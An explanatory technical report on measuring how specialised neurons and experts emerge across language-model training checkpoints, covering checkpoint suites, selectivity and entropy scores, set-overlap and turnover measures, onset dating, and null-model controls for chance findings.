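# How specialised groups of neurons emerge during language-model training, and how the change is measured across checkpoints

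## Neurons, checkpoints and what it means to specialise

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are built from a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from one position in the text to another, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. The neurons are the units inside the feed-forward part, and there are usually thousands in each layer. In a trained model, some neurons respond mostly to French, others to program code or to plural nouns. Before training, any such preference is an accident of the random starting weights. Researchers study how neurons specialise during training, mostly by saving copies of the model as it trains and running the same measurement on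 each copy.

### What a neuron computes

Let $x$ be the list of numbers that represents one token on its way into a feed-forward layer. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, leave out the constant bias terms and write the layer's output as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d_{ff}}\sigma\left(w_i^{\mathrm{in}}\cdot x\right)w_i^{\mathrm{out}}$$

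Neuron $i$ has a vector of input weights, $w_i^{\mathrm{in}}$, whose dot product with $x$ is large when $x$ points in the same direction. The function $\sigma$ converts this dot product into the neuron's activation, typically turning negative values into zero or something close to it. The activation scales a second vector, the output weights $w_i^{\mathrm{out}}$, and the layer adds up the scaled vectors of all $d_{ff}$ neurons. The input weights therefore determine what the neuron responds to, and the output weights determine what it contributes. A neuron with zero activation contributes nothing for that token.

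Many newer models use a gated version with two input vectors per neuron. In OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the activation is $\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i\cdot x)\,(u_i\cdot x)$, where SiLU is a smooth function that stays near zero for very negative inputs. *Output Dilution* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) sets out the computation. A gated activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, so measuring how strongly a neuron fires requires first deciding how to treat the sign.

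*Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (Wang, Minervini and Ponti, 2024) uses "neuron" to mean one coordinate of the vector that passes between layers. This vector has 1,024 coordinates in the paper's smallest model. To avoid confusion, this report calls such a coordinate a hidden dimension and uses "neuron" only for a feed-forward unit.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its layers has 64 small feed-forward blocks, the experts, in place of one large one, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, give the layer's output as

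$$\mathrm{MoE}(x)=\sum_{i\in \mathrm{Top}\text{-}k(r(x))}\mathrm{softmax}(r(x))_i\,E_i(x)$$

where $r(x)$ is the router's score for each expert, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The model has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them on any one token. Each expert is itself an ordinary feed-forward layer with 1,024 neurons, which over 16 layers makes a little more than a million neurons. One can therefore ask about specialised experts or about specialised neurons inside them. The two are easy to mix up, because a neuron in an expert that the router passes over contributes nothing, whatever its own weights would have produced. Reblitz-Richardson got round this by bypassing the router and computing all 64 experts' outputs for every text.

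### Training, checkpoints, seeds and ablation

Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns to predict the next token on a very large body of text. At each step, the model processes a batch of text. The training program then computes the loss, which is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that came next, and slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia family of models for studies of training. Their pre-training took 143,000 steps with batches of about 2.1 million tokens, or some 300 billion tokens in all (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*).

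A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at a known training step. A neuron keeps its position throughout a run, so the 300th neuron of layer 4 at step 1,000 is the same unit at step 100,000, with altered weights. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) uses this to follow neuron positions across 43 OLMoE checkpoints. Every checkpoint receives the same input text, so any change in activation comes from the weights.

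A neuron's address in one run does not identify a matching neuron in another. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, and a new seed gives new starting weights. The 300th neuron in one run therefore has no particular relation to the 300th in another, and researchers have to match neurons by what they do. Usually the seed also changes the order of the data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is a set of repeat runs of the smaller Pythia models. Its training code shuffles documents before packing them into sequences, so changing the seed also changes the sequences themselves, and each run ends up with some that no other run has.

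Ablation means replacing a component's activation with zero, or with its average, and measuring how much worse the model performs. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes zeroing all the weights of one expert in a finished model, leaving the router unchanged, and recomputing the loss on a fixed set of 16,384 tokens. Repeating this for every expert in every layer shows how much the model depended on each expert for that text, as measured by the rise in loss. Testing whether the model depended on an expert for French in particular would require comparing the rise on French text with the rise on other text.

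### Three meanings of "specialised"

A paper that reports specialised neurons may be making any of three claims. The first is selectivity, meaning that a neuron responds more strongly or more often to one category of input. The second is dependence, meaning that the model's predictions for one category get worse without the neuron. The third is grouping, meaning that neurons with similar behaviour form a cluster, because they fire together or sit in the same expert.

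It is tempting to treat these as three views of one fact, and they can come apart completely. Take a model that reads French and English, and five neurons from one of its layers, with invented numbers:

| Neuron | Mean activation, French / English | Rise in loss without it, French / English | Fires together with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 / 0.1 | 0.00 / 0.00 | no other neuron |
| B | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.30 / 0.00 | no other neuron |
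| C, D and E, each | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.00 / 0.00 | the other two |

Neuron A is highly selective, but the model does just as well without it, perhaps because an attention layer already supplies what A adds. Neuron B is equally active in French and English, but removing it worsens only the French predictions because another component can replace it in English. Neurons C, D and E all fire on the token after a comma. They form a group, but they are not selective for either language, and the model can do without any one of them because the other two do the same work. Removing all three at once might well raise the loss, so ablating neurons one at a time can miss a dependence that is spread over a group.

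Zhang and colleagues treat selectivity and grouping as separate questions, then test whether the model depends on particular neurons by disturbing their activations. Disturbing the 3% of experts most tied to a function brought performance close to random guessing. It did more damage than disturbing the same number of neurons chosen individually for their link to that function.

The presence of information does not establish any of the three claims. Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear classifier on the output of each of OLMoE's 1,024 experts (64 in each of 16 layers) to separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones. The classifier was more than 75% accurate for 1,020 of them. The experts therefore hold a lot of information about morality but are not specialised for it, since they all have it to nearly the same degree.

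### Why one neuron need not mean one function

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features of the text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model has more features to represent than neurons, so it stores features as overlapping patterns of activity across neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) take this explanation from Elhage and colleagues (2022) in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*.

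Suppose two neurons have activations of (1, 0) for French text, (0, 1) for chemistry and (0.7, 0.7) for legal text. Three features now share two neurons, and a later layer that reads both neurons can usually distinguish them. However, the features can interfere with each other: a French chemistry text gives (1, 1), which resembles a strong signal for legal text. If French chemistry is rare in the training data, this error does little harm on average, and sharing the neurons is beneficial overall.

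A neuron's label always depends on the categories that researchers test. If they test the first of these neurons only on French and English news, it looks like a clean French neuron, because the test includes no legal text. Ablating it would damage the model's performance on legal text as well as French. A search for a neuron dedicated to legal text would find none, even though the model represents legal text well.

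There is evidence of this in real models. Zhang and colleagues compared the top 1% of neurons for recognising correct factual statements with the top 1% for tasks such as judging sentiment, and found more overlap than in models with random weights. Dravid and colleagues compared two neurons that both activate on JavaScript. They used each one as a filter to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, and scored the result by F1, which is 1 when the filter finds every JavaScript function and nothing else. One neuron, from the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, scored 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 of a random draw, and seems to respond to web-programming syntax in general. So some neurons have something very close to a single function, but the two neurons looked alike until they were tested against neighbouring categories.

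### The models that make the research possible

Researchers need weights from before specialisation appeared to study how it emerges, but most developers publish only the finished model. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues surveyed model families and counted the checkpoints for the model with the fewest in each family. They found 30 for GPT-Neo, eight for the multilingual model BLOOM and two for OPT. The Pythia family has 154 for every model, including one from before the first training step. All Pythia models were trained on the same data in the same order, and researchers can reconstruct any batch.

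Two years earlier, Stanford CRFM (2021), a research centre, had trained GPT-2 models in two sizes, five of each size with different seeds, and saved about 610 checkpoints of every model. According to its published schedule, the checkpoints are closest together at the very start of training. Ai2 has released checkpoints for several generations of its models. It announced more than 500 for the first, at intervals of 1,000 steps (*OLMo*, 2024), and on its *OLMo* code page it promises checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps for OLMo 2. But the first available checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 comes after a billion tokens (*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, 2026). Ai2 later retrained the 1-billion-parameter model from its starting weights, for the early steps only. In the model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, Ai2 warns that this rerun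 is not identical to the official run.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes training the newer Olmo 3 first on a 6-trillion-token mix, then in further stages. The 7-billion-parameter version has a checkpoint at step 0, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports later checkpoints roughly every 4 billion tokens. BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, lists checkpoints at eight training steps in its model card, *BLOOM LM* (2022).

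| Suite | Runs | Earliest checkpoint | Spacing after that | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 16 models, 70M to 12B parameters | Step 0 | Steps 1, 2, 4 and so on to 512, then every 1,000 to 143,000 | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias | Nine new seeds for each of five sizes, 14M to 410M | Step 0 | As Pythia | van der Wal and colleagues |
| Stanford GPT-2 | Five seeds at 124M, five at 355M | Within the first 10 steps | Every 10 steps to 100, every 50 to 2,000, every 100 to 20,000, every 1,000 to 400,000 | Stanford CRFM |
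| OLMo 2 1B, early rerun | One | Step 0 | Every 1,000 steps to 36,000 | Ai2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | One | Step 0 | About every 4B tokens | *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* |
| OLMoE | One | Step 5,000 (20B tokens) | Every 5,000 steps to 1,220,000 | Reblitz-Richardson |
| BLOOM 1.1B | One | Step 1,000 | 10,000, 100,000, then every 100,000 to 600,000 | BigScience |

Repeat runs with early checkpoints exist only for small models, with at most 410 million parameters. Ai2 repeated the second training stage of OLMo 2 with different seeds, but those runs all start from the same first-stage weights, and whatever specialisation they contain probably formed mostly during the first stage.

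A suite whose first checkpoint comes late cannot show the onset of specialisation. In PolyPythias, accuracy on test questions begins to climb around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens, and each run has 11 checkpoints from before that point. OLMoE's first checkpoint comes after ten times as much text. By then, Muennighoff and colleagues found, up to about 60% of the router's choices already match those of the finished model, and Reblitz-Richardson's best classifiers for moral content are 92.1% accurate. *FLAME-MoE* (2025), which follows a different mixture-of-experts model, reports that agreement with the final routing rises sharply within the first few thousand steps. OpenMoE, also a mixture-of-experts model, has a checkpoint only every 200 billion tokens because its developers were short of storage. *OpenMoE* (2024) explains that they had not expected the routing to settle so early,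 so they have no checkpoints from the period when it did.

A step-0 checkpoint is of limited use if the next one comes much later in training. Olmo 3's second checkpoint is at around 4 billion tokens. In Pythia, the climb has already started by that point, but batch sizes and learning rates differ enough that the same timing may not apply to Olmo 3.

Wang and colleagues found that some of the released BLOOM checkpoints were duplicates, which left them with six, eight and four usable checkpoints for the three model sizes they studied. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, had to discard two apparently corrupted checkpoints from each of their two BLOOM models. At step 1,000, the earliest they could examine, a classifier could already identify the input language from any layer of the 560-million-parameter model. Without a step-0 checkpoint for comparison,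 one cannot tell how much of this language information the model had learned and how much came from the input tokens, which differ between languages anyway. Riemenschneider and Frank also trained their own model, with 257 million parameters and 16 languages, and saved a checkpoint at every power-of-two step.

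## Scores for selectivity, sharing and turnover

Some of the scores that researchers compute at each checkpoint describe a single neuron, some compare sets of neurons, and some compare the same neurons at two checkpoints. The choice of score matters because one can stay flat while another changes greatly over the same period of training.

### Average precision: the neuron as a detector

Take a collection of sentences, some of which contain a given concept, and sort them by how strongly one neuron activates on each. If the neuron detects the concept, the sentences that contain it (the positives) will be near the top. Average precision turns the ordering into a number. Go down the list and, at each positive, work out what share of the sentences so far are positive. The score is the mean of these shares:

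$$\mathrm{AP}=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{i\,:\,y_i=1}\frac{\text{positives among the first } i \text{ sentences}}{i}$$

Here $P$ is the number of positives, and $y_i=1$ means that the sentence in place $i$ is positive. With positives in places 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1, 2/3 and 1/2, and the average precision is 0.72. A perfect detector scores 1. In a large sample, a neuron that orders the sentences at random scores about the proportion of positives. Riemenschneider and Frank used between 100 and 1,000 English positives per concept, against 1,000 negatives, so the random score ranges from 0.09 for the rarest concepts to 0.5 for the most common. A score of 0.6 is therefore far above chance for the rarest concepts but only slightly above it for the most common.

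A neuron has an activation for every token, but the formula needs one value per sentence. Riemenschneider and Frank use the largest activation in the sentence, as do Zhang and colleagues. A neuron that fires on a single word therefore counts the same as one that fires equally strongly throughout. Zhang and colleagues computed the score for 576 yes-or-no distinctions, 529 of which concerned the sense of an ambiguous word. They scored an expert by averaging over its neurons.

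Average precision depends only on the order in which a neuron's activations rank the sentences, so shrinking all the activations a hundredfold leaves it unchanged. It also does not depend on the neuron's output weights, so a neuron whose output weights are close to zero can score 1 and still contribute almost nothing to the prediction. A neuron that becomes inactive whenever the concept appears scores below the floor, although its inactivity carries as much information as another neuron's firing.

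### Entropy: how firing is spread over categories

Average precision compares one category with everything else. For languages, researchers more often want to know how a neuron's activity is spread over all of them, and the usual measure is language activation probability entropy, or LAPE, from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. Let $p_k$ be the fraction of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron fires, meaning that its activation is above zero. Dividing each $p_k$ by their sum gives shares $q_k$ that add up to one, and the score is the entropy of these shares:

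$$q_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j},\qquad \mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_{k=1}^{L} q_k\ln q_k$$

The entropy of a neuron's normalised firing rates across languages is zero if the neuron fires in only one language, and $\ln L$ if it fires equally often in all $L$ languages. Tang and colleagues count a gated neuron as firing whenever its SiLU factor is above zero, regardless of the other factor.

Here is an invented neuron at two checkpoints:

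| | French | German | Polish | Spanish | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early: firing rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
| Early: share | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 1.386 |
| Later: firing rate | 40% | 5% | 5% | 10% | |
| Later: share | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 0.983 |

The early value is $\ln 4$, the maximum for four languages. The later one is the sum of 0.270 for French, 0.207 each for German and Polish, and 0.299 for Spanish. (A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.)

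Dividing by the sum removes information about how often the neuron fires overall, so firing rates of 4%, 0.5%, 0.5% and 1% would also give 0.983. Tang and colleagues therefore take the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy and keep only those whose firing rate in at least one language exceeds the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, that percentile is 51.5%, so the neuron in the table, which peaks at 40%, would be excluded. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, reports thresholds of 53.1% and 55.4% for two other models and warns that the results depend heavily on such thresholds. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues vary the entropy cut-off from 1% to 5%.

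A count based on a percentage cut-off cannot show specialisation growing across checkpoints, because it selects about the same number of neurons at each one. Tang and colleagues report about 23,000 language-specific neurons in that model, which is 1% of its 2.29 million, and the 1% with the lowest entropy would contain about as many at step 0. Measuring growth requires a fixed entropy value or a comparison of the whole distribution of entropies. The firing-rate filter also shifts during training. If the network as a whole fires less often as it trains, the 95th percentile drops, and a neuron can enter the set without having changed.

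The score also depends on which languages are in the test. Without Spanish, the same neuron's later entropy falls to 0.639, or from 71% of the possible maximum to 58%. With all four languages included, a neuron that fires on 40% of tokens in both French and Spanish and never in the other two scores 0.693, lower than the mainly French neuron. This is intended, because Tang and colleagues count neurons that favour one or two languages, and about a quarter of their Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same ones. But a neuron could switch from French to Polish between checkpoints with no change in entropy. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) requires a dominant language as well as low entropy, and recording the dominant language at each checkpoint would reveal the switch.

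A firing rate counts an activation of 0.01 the same as an activation of 10. Tang and colleagues compared firing rates with mean activations in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 by selecting neurons with each method, setting them to zero, and measuring the damage to every language. Removing neurons selected by firing rate mostly damaged the language they were selected for, while the damage from removing those selected by mean activation spread to other languages. For example, removing Indonesian neurons also hurt Spanish. Counting small activations as firing therefore seems to do little harm when picking out neurons for a language, but it leaves the size of a neuron's effect unknown. *PolyFact* (2026) uses LAPE to compare versions of a model before and after fine-tuning. Because it did not intervene on the neurons, it treats a shift between layers as a change in where language-selective activity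 occurs, and not as evidence that any layer had become neutral between languages.

Entropy doesn't require labelled categories. *TopK Language Models* (2025) computes it over the whole vocabulary, using a unit's mean activation on each token in place of a firing rate. The units are hidden dimensions in a model whose layers keep only the largest activations and set the rest to zero. The lower end of the entropy range fell during training, which the paper attributes to progressive specialisation. The paper also has a "semantic" version, which measures the similarity between each pair of tokens that activate a unit most and computes the entropy of the histogram of similarities. This version is less convincing because its entropy is low whenever the similarities are all about equal, so tokens that were equally unrelated to each other would also be scored as coherent.

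### Overlap between sets

To test whether French and Spanish share specialised neurons, researchers first choose a set for each language, usually the $k$ neurons with the highest scores. The overlap of the two sets is the number of neurons they have in common, divided by $k$. Zhang and colleagues used the top 1% of neurons in each layer, and Riemenschneider and Frank used the top 500 in the whole model.

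An overlap of 20% between French and Spanish is hard to interpret alone. Even two samples of French text will not give identical sets, because some neurons sit near the cut-off and change sides with the choice of sentences. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* therefore splits the text for each category $d$ into two samples with no documents in common. With $T_d$ and $T_d'$ for the sets from the two samples, and $T_c$ for the set of another category,

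$$O_{\text{same}}=\frac{|T_d\cap T_d'|}{k},\qquad O_{\text{cross}}=\frac{|T_d\cap T_c|}{k},\qquad \text{overlap gap}=O_{\text{same}}-O_{\text{cross}}$$

Averaging over all categories and pairs of categories then gives one gap for the model. The gap would be about zero if the categories did not affect which neurons score highest.

The paper ranks neurons by the total size of what they add to the layer's output for a category, including the router's weight. It repeats the comparison for four values of $k$ in several finished models, among them OLMoE and Qwen3, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. The overlaps and gaps, in percent and percentage points:

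| Share of neurons selected | OLMoE: same / cross | OLMoE: gap | Qwen3: same / cross | Qwen3: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 68.1 / 12.6 | 55.4 | 54.0 / 9.0 | 45.0 |
| 3.125% | 72.8 / 19.6 | 53.2 | 61.3 / 12.4 | 48.9 |
| 6.25% | 74.3 / 23.7 | 50.7 | 66.1 / 16.3 | 49.8 |
| 12.5% | 76.4 / 30.9 | 45.5 | 72.1 / 23.8 | 48.2 |

Both overlaps rise with $k$ because they must reach 100% when the sets include every neuron. The gap follows no regular pattern. OLMoE looks clearly more specialised than Qwen3 at 1% but slightly less specialised at 12.5%. A gap can only be interpreted together with its $k$, and a trend across checkpoints is more believable if it holds for several values of $k$.

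Some papers instead report the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. For sets of equal size, an overlap of $O$ corresponds to a Jaccard index of $O/(2-O)$, so 74% becomes 0.59. Comparing one paper's overlap directly with another's Jaccard index would therefore suggest a difference even if the sets overlapped equally in both papers.

### Turnover, and a gap that hides it

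Nothing in the overlap gap refers to particular neurons, only to how far sets agree at one moment. Let the invented neuron be number 10 in a layer of 20, and let each language's specialised set be its top four:

| Specialised set | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| French, sample 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 10, 11, 12 |
| French, sample 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 10, 11, 13 |
| Spanish, sample 1 | 4, 6, 7, 8 | 6, 12, 14, 15 |
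| Spanish, sample 2 | 4, 6, 7, 9 | 6, 14, 15, 16 |

At the early checkpoint, the two samples of each language share three neurons out of four, or 75%. French and Spanish share only neuron 4 on the first sample, or 25%, so the gap is 50 points. At the later checkpoint, the two languages share neuron 12 instead, but the overlaps are again 75% and 25%, so the gap is unchanged. Only neuron 1 has stayed in the first French set and only neuron 6 in the first Spanish one, so turnover is 75% for both. Two sets of four drawn at random from 20 neurons would share 0.8 neurons on average, slightly less than the one that stayed in each set here. Neuron 10 was equally active in every language at the early checkpoint and is now among the top French neurons.

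*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* finds a gap of 48 to 50 points in OLMoE at every pre-training checkpoint it examined, but the ranking of neurons at the last checkpoint has a correlation of only 0.337 with the ranking at the first.

Zhang and colleagues introduced the stabilisation score to measure such changes in ranking. For a given category and layer, take the scores of all $n$ neurons at two adjacent checkpoints, replace them by ranks, and compute Spearman's correlation. If $d_i$ is the change in neuron $i$'s rank and there are no ties,

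$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The result is 1 when the order is unchanged and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Zhang and colleagues chose ranks because the raw scores differ in scale across functions and layers.

In the invented layer, suppose that neurons 2, 3 and 4, which ranked 2 to 4 for French, have traded places with neurons 10, 11 and 12, while the other neurons kept their ranks. Six neurons have moved by eight places, which gives $\rho=0.71$. In a realistic layer, the same turnover can have almost no effect on the correlation. If a layer has 4,000 neurons with a specialised set of 40, and the neurons ranked 11 to 40 trade places with those ranked 41 to 70, three quarters of the set are new, but the correlation is above 0.9999. The correlation covers the whole layer, most of which has little to do with the category, so it should be reported with a direct count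 of turnover in the top set.

Neuron rankings can also change substantially over training even when adjacent checkpoints are highly correlated. In OLMoE, the median correlation between neighbouring pre-training checkpoints is 0.939, but there are 33 such steps between the first checkpoint and the last. If every step reshuffled the ranks independently, the correlations would roughly multiply, giving $0.939^{33}$, or about 0.13. The measured correlation between the first and last checkpoints is higher, at 0.337, presumably because some neurons keep their rank throughout or some changes are later reversed. The adjacent scores cannot distinguish between these explanations, which is a good reason to report the first-to-last correlation as well.

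### Concentration: the Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure how unequally income is distributed. Applied to $n$ experts with scores $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and mean $\bar{s}$, it is

$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j|s_i-s_j|}{2n^2\,\bar{s}}$$

The Gini coefficient is zero when all the scores are equal and $1-1/n$ when one of $n$ experts has everything. It suits quantities that can really be zero, such as the number of tokens the router sends to each expert. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) uses it this way and finds that, in the deepest layers of two models, the router distributes Hebrew text among the experts much more unequally than English text. *Modularity in Transformers* (2024) uses a similar measure for how a set of selected neurons is spread across clusters. It sorts the clusters from fullest to emptiest, plots the running total, and takes the area under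 the curve, which is 0.5 for an even spread and 1 when a single cluster holds every neuron. Doubling the area and subtracting one gives approximately the Gini coefficient.

Accuracies are less suitable because guessing already gives 50% on a yes-or-no question. With accuracies between 0.5 and 1, the coefficient cannot rise above 0.17, however unequal the experts are. If one expert in a layer of 64 classified every sentence correctly and the other 63 guessed, which is about as specialised as a layer could be, the coefficient would be 0.015. Reblitz-Richardson computed it for the 64 classifiers of moral content, one per expert, in OLMoE's most accurate layer. It stayed between 0.012 and 0.018 at all 11 checkpoints tested. The paper concludes that specialisation never emerges, but that range includes the value an extremely specialised layer would produce.

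The conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. In the finished model, the worst of the 64 classifiers in that layer is right 84.4% of the time, which rules out a lone specialist. Subtracting 0.5 from each accuracy before computing the coefficient would have shown this properly. The lone specialist would then score 0.98, and OLMoE, with a mean accuracy near 93%, only about 0.03 to 0.04. However, rescaling cannot recover differences that the test was too easy to reveal. When all the scores are near the maximum, two experts with almost the same accuracy may differ considerably in how well they would handle harder sentences.

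The same crowding affects measures of turnover. Reblitz-Richardson also compared the five best experts at neighbouring checkpoints and found a Jaccard index of about 0.09, against roughly 0.045 for sets drawn at random. The test had only 96 texts, so each counts for about one percentage point, and which of 64 nearly equal experts finish in the top five is probably largely luck. The low overlap is therefore weak evidence that experts constantly exchange roles.

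### Reading a date off a curve

Any of these scores gives a curve when plotted against training steps, and researchers would like to say when specialisation began. Let the invented neuron have these entropies at six checkpoints:

| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 1.386 | 1.380 | 1.300 | 1.050 | 0.983 | 0.983 |

The simplest way to date the onset is to choose a threshold and find where the curve crosses it. With a threshold of 1.2 nats, onset falls between steps 2,000 and 4,000. With 1.35 it falls between steps 1,000 and 2,000, and with 1.0 between steps 4,000 and 8,000. All three thresholds are defensible, so a reported onset should include the threshold used, preferably one chosen before seeing the curve.

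Change-point methods avoid choosing a level. The basic version splits the checkpoints into an earlier and a later group, replaces each group by its mean, and picks the split $\tau$ with the smallest total squared error:

$$\hat{\tau}=\arg\min_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t\le\tau}(y_t-\bar{y}_{\text{before}})^2+\sum_{t>\tau}(y_t-\bar{y}_{\text{after}})^2\right]$$

Here $y_t$ is the score at checkpoint $t$. For the six entropies, splitting between steps 2,000 and 4,000 leaves an error of 0.008, and moving the split one checkpoint either way raises it to about 0.07. The formula always returns an onset, even when there is none. For a curve that declines steadily throughout, it places one somewhere near the middle. Before accepting the result, it is worth checking that two flat levels fit better than a sloping line.

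Neither method can date a change more precisely than the spacing of the checkpoints allows. With checkpoints only at steps 0, 8,000 and 16,000, we would know only that the entropy fell sometime in the first 8,000 steps. Drawing a line between the points and reading off step 3,700 would add no information. Checkpoints at powers of two locate any event to within a factor of two, which is useful early in training but very coarse later. Riemenschneider and Frank therefore added checkpoints every 5,000 steps to those at powers of two. OLMoE's overlap gap is already 49.7 points at its first checkpoint, so the gap opened sometime in the first 20 billion tokens.

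Uneven spacing also distorts a change-point fit, because each checkpoint counts equally in the sum. Of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, 142 come after step 1,000, so they will dominate the fit unless one weights or thins the points.

The stabilisation score compares neighbouring checkpoints, so checkpoint spacing affects the score itself as well as the dates based on it. Zhang and colleagues trained two models and took a score of 0.9 as their threshold. Experts reached it after around 15% of training and neurons after around 75%. If they had saved checkpoints twice as often, each model would have changed less between neighbouring checkpoints, so the correlations would have been higher and both dates would probably have been earlier. A falling learning rate has a similar effect, because it shrinks the weight changes at each step whether or not the neurons have settled into roles. The percentages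 are therefore poor guides to when another model stabilises.

The finding that experts stabilise before neurons is more reliable, because both were compared at the same checkpoints. However, an expert's score is an average over many neurons, and averages fluctuate less than the individual values. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by randomly grouping the neurons into sets the same size as the experts. The real experts stabilised faster than the random groups, so averaging alone does not explain why they stabilise before individual neurons.

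## Chance, selection and confounded labels within one training run

Ranking neurons by any of these scores will put some neuron first for French, even if no neuron in the network is specialised for French. Researchers have to show first that the top neurons score higher than they would by chance, and then that they respond to French itself rather than to something that tends to occur with it.

### The best of many noisy scores

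Each neuron in a layer of 10,000 can be scored by its mean activation on 100 French sentences minus its mean on 100 English ones. If no neuron prefers either language and activations vary between sentences with a standard deviation of 1, the scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2/100}$, or 0.14. The highest of 10,000 independent normal draws is on average 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the best "French neuron" will score about 0.54. A significance test on this neuron alone would give a p-value of about 0.0001, yet its expected score on new sentences is zero. The top 100 neurons average 0.38 on the sentences used to select them and zero on new ones.

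Real scores mix signal with noise. If each accounts for half of the variance between neurons, the selected neurons' lead over the average neuron shrinks by about half on fresh text. Some drop is therefore normal, and the score on fresh text is the one to report.

Selection can also make a specialised group seem to emerge when overall specialisation has not increased. Suppose neurons' preferences drift at random during training, and a researcher picks the 1% that score highest for French at the last checkpoint and traces their scores back to the first. At the last checkpoint, these neurons average 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If first and last scores have a correlation of 0.3, the same neurons average only 0.8 standard deviations above the mean at the first checkpoint, so their scores rise as if a group of French neurons had formed. Measuring the scores on new text would not remove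 this rise, because the preferences are real at each checkpoint. Tracing the top 1% at the first checkpoint forwards would give a matching decline, showing that some neurons lost their preference for French as others gained it.

Sets of neurons can also overlap by chance. If two sets of $k$ neurons are drawn at random from a layer of $N$, they share $k^2/N$ neurons on average. Two sets of 100 from a layer of 10,000 share one neuron on average, and four or more about 2% of the time. Chance overlap is much larger in a smaller layer. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) ranked the 768 hidden dimensions in a layer of multilingual BERT by how much they differed between singular and plural words. The top 100 for Spanish and the top 100 for French shared 70 dimensions, compared with about 13 expected by chance.

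The formula assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be in a set. This assumption fails in a mixture-of-experts model if the selected neurons are concentrated in a few experts. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* therefore calculates the overlap expected by chance by fixing how many neurons each expert contributes and drawing them at random within that expert. For the top 6.25% of Qwen3's neurons, this raises the expected overlap between two samples of one category from 6% to 38%. The observed overlap was 66%, so about half of the apparent excess came from the choice of experts.

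### Null models

A null model shows what an analysis returns when there is no specialisation to find. Each control removes a different explanation:

| Control | Rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Select neurons on discovery text, measure them on separate validation text | Quirks of the documents used for selection | Anything the two samples share, such as topic or source |
| Shuffle the category labels and repeat the whole analysis | Luck, including the luck of picking the best of many neurons | Any property that goes with the real labels |
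| Run the analysis on an untrained network | Selectivity that comes from the input tokens and the architecture | Learned responses to some other property |
| Put trained neurons into random groups | Effects of averaging, and traits common to all trained neurons | Other reasons why real groups behave alike, such as receiving the same tokens |
| Misalign the input between two models | Matches due to the matching method or to the spread of activations | Shared responses to something trivial, such as one common token |

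Shuffling should move labels between whole documents, because sentences from the same document resemble each other and are not independent evidence. This need not take much compute. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that 20 repetitions are enough to allow a p-value as low as 1/21, just under 0.05.

That paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people in social situations to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. The paper's experiment passes 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights. Some components of the activations correlated with whether a review was positive at p < 0.05, and a classifier trained on the activations did better than guessing. Correcting for the number of tests deals with the chance correlations, but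 effects that far exceed chance and are no larger than in a randomised network are harder to deal with.

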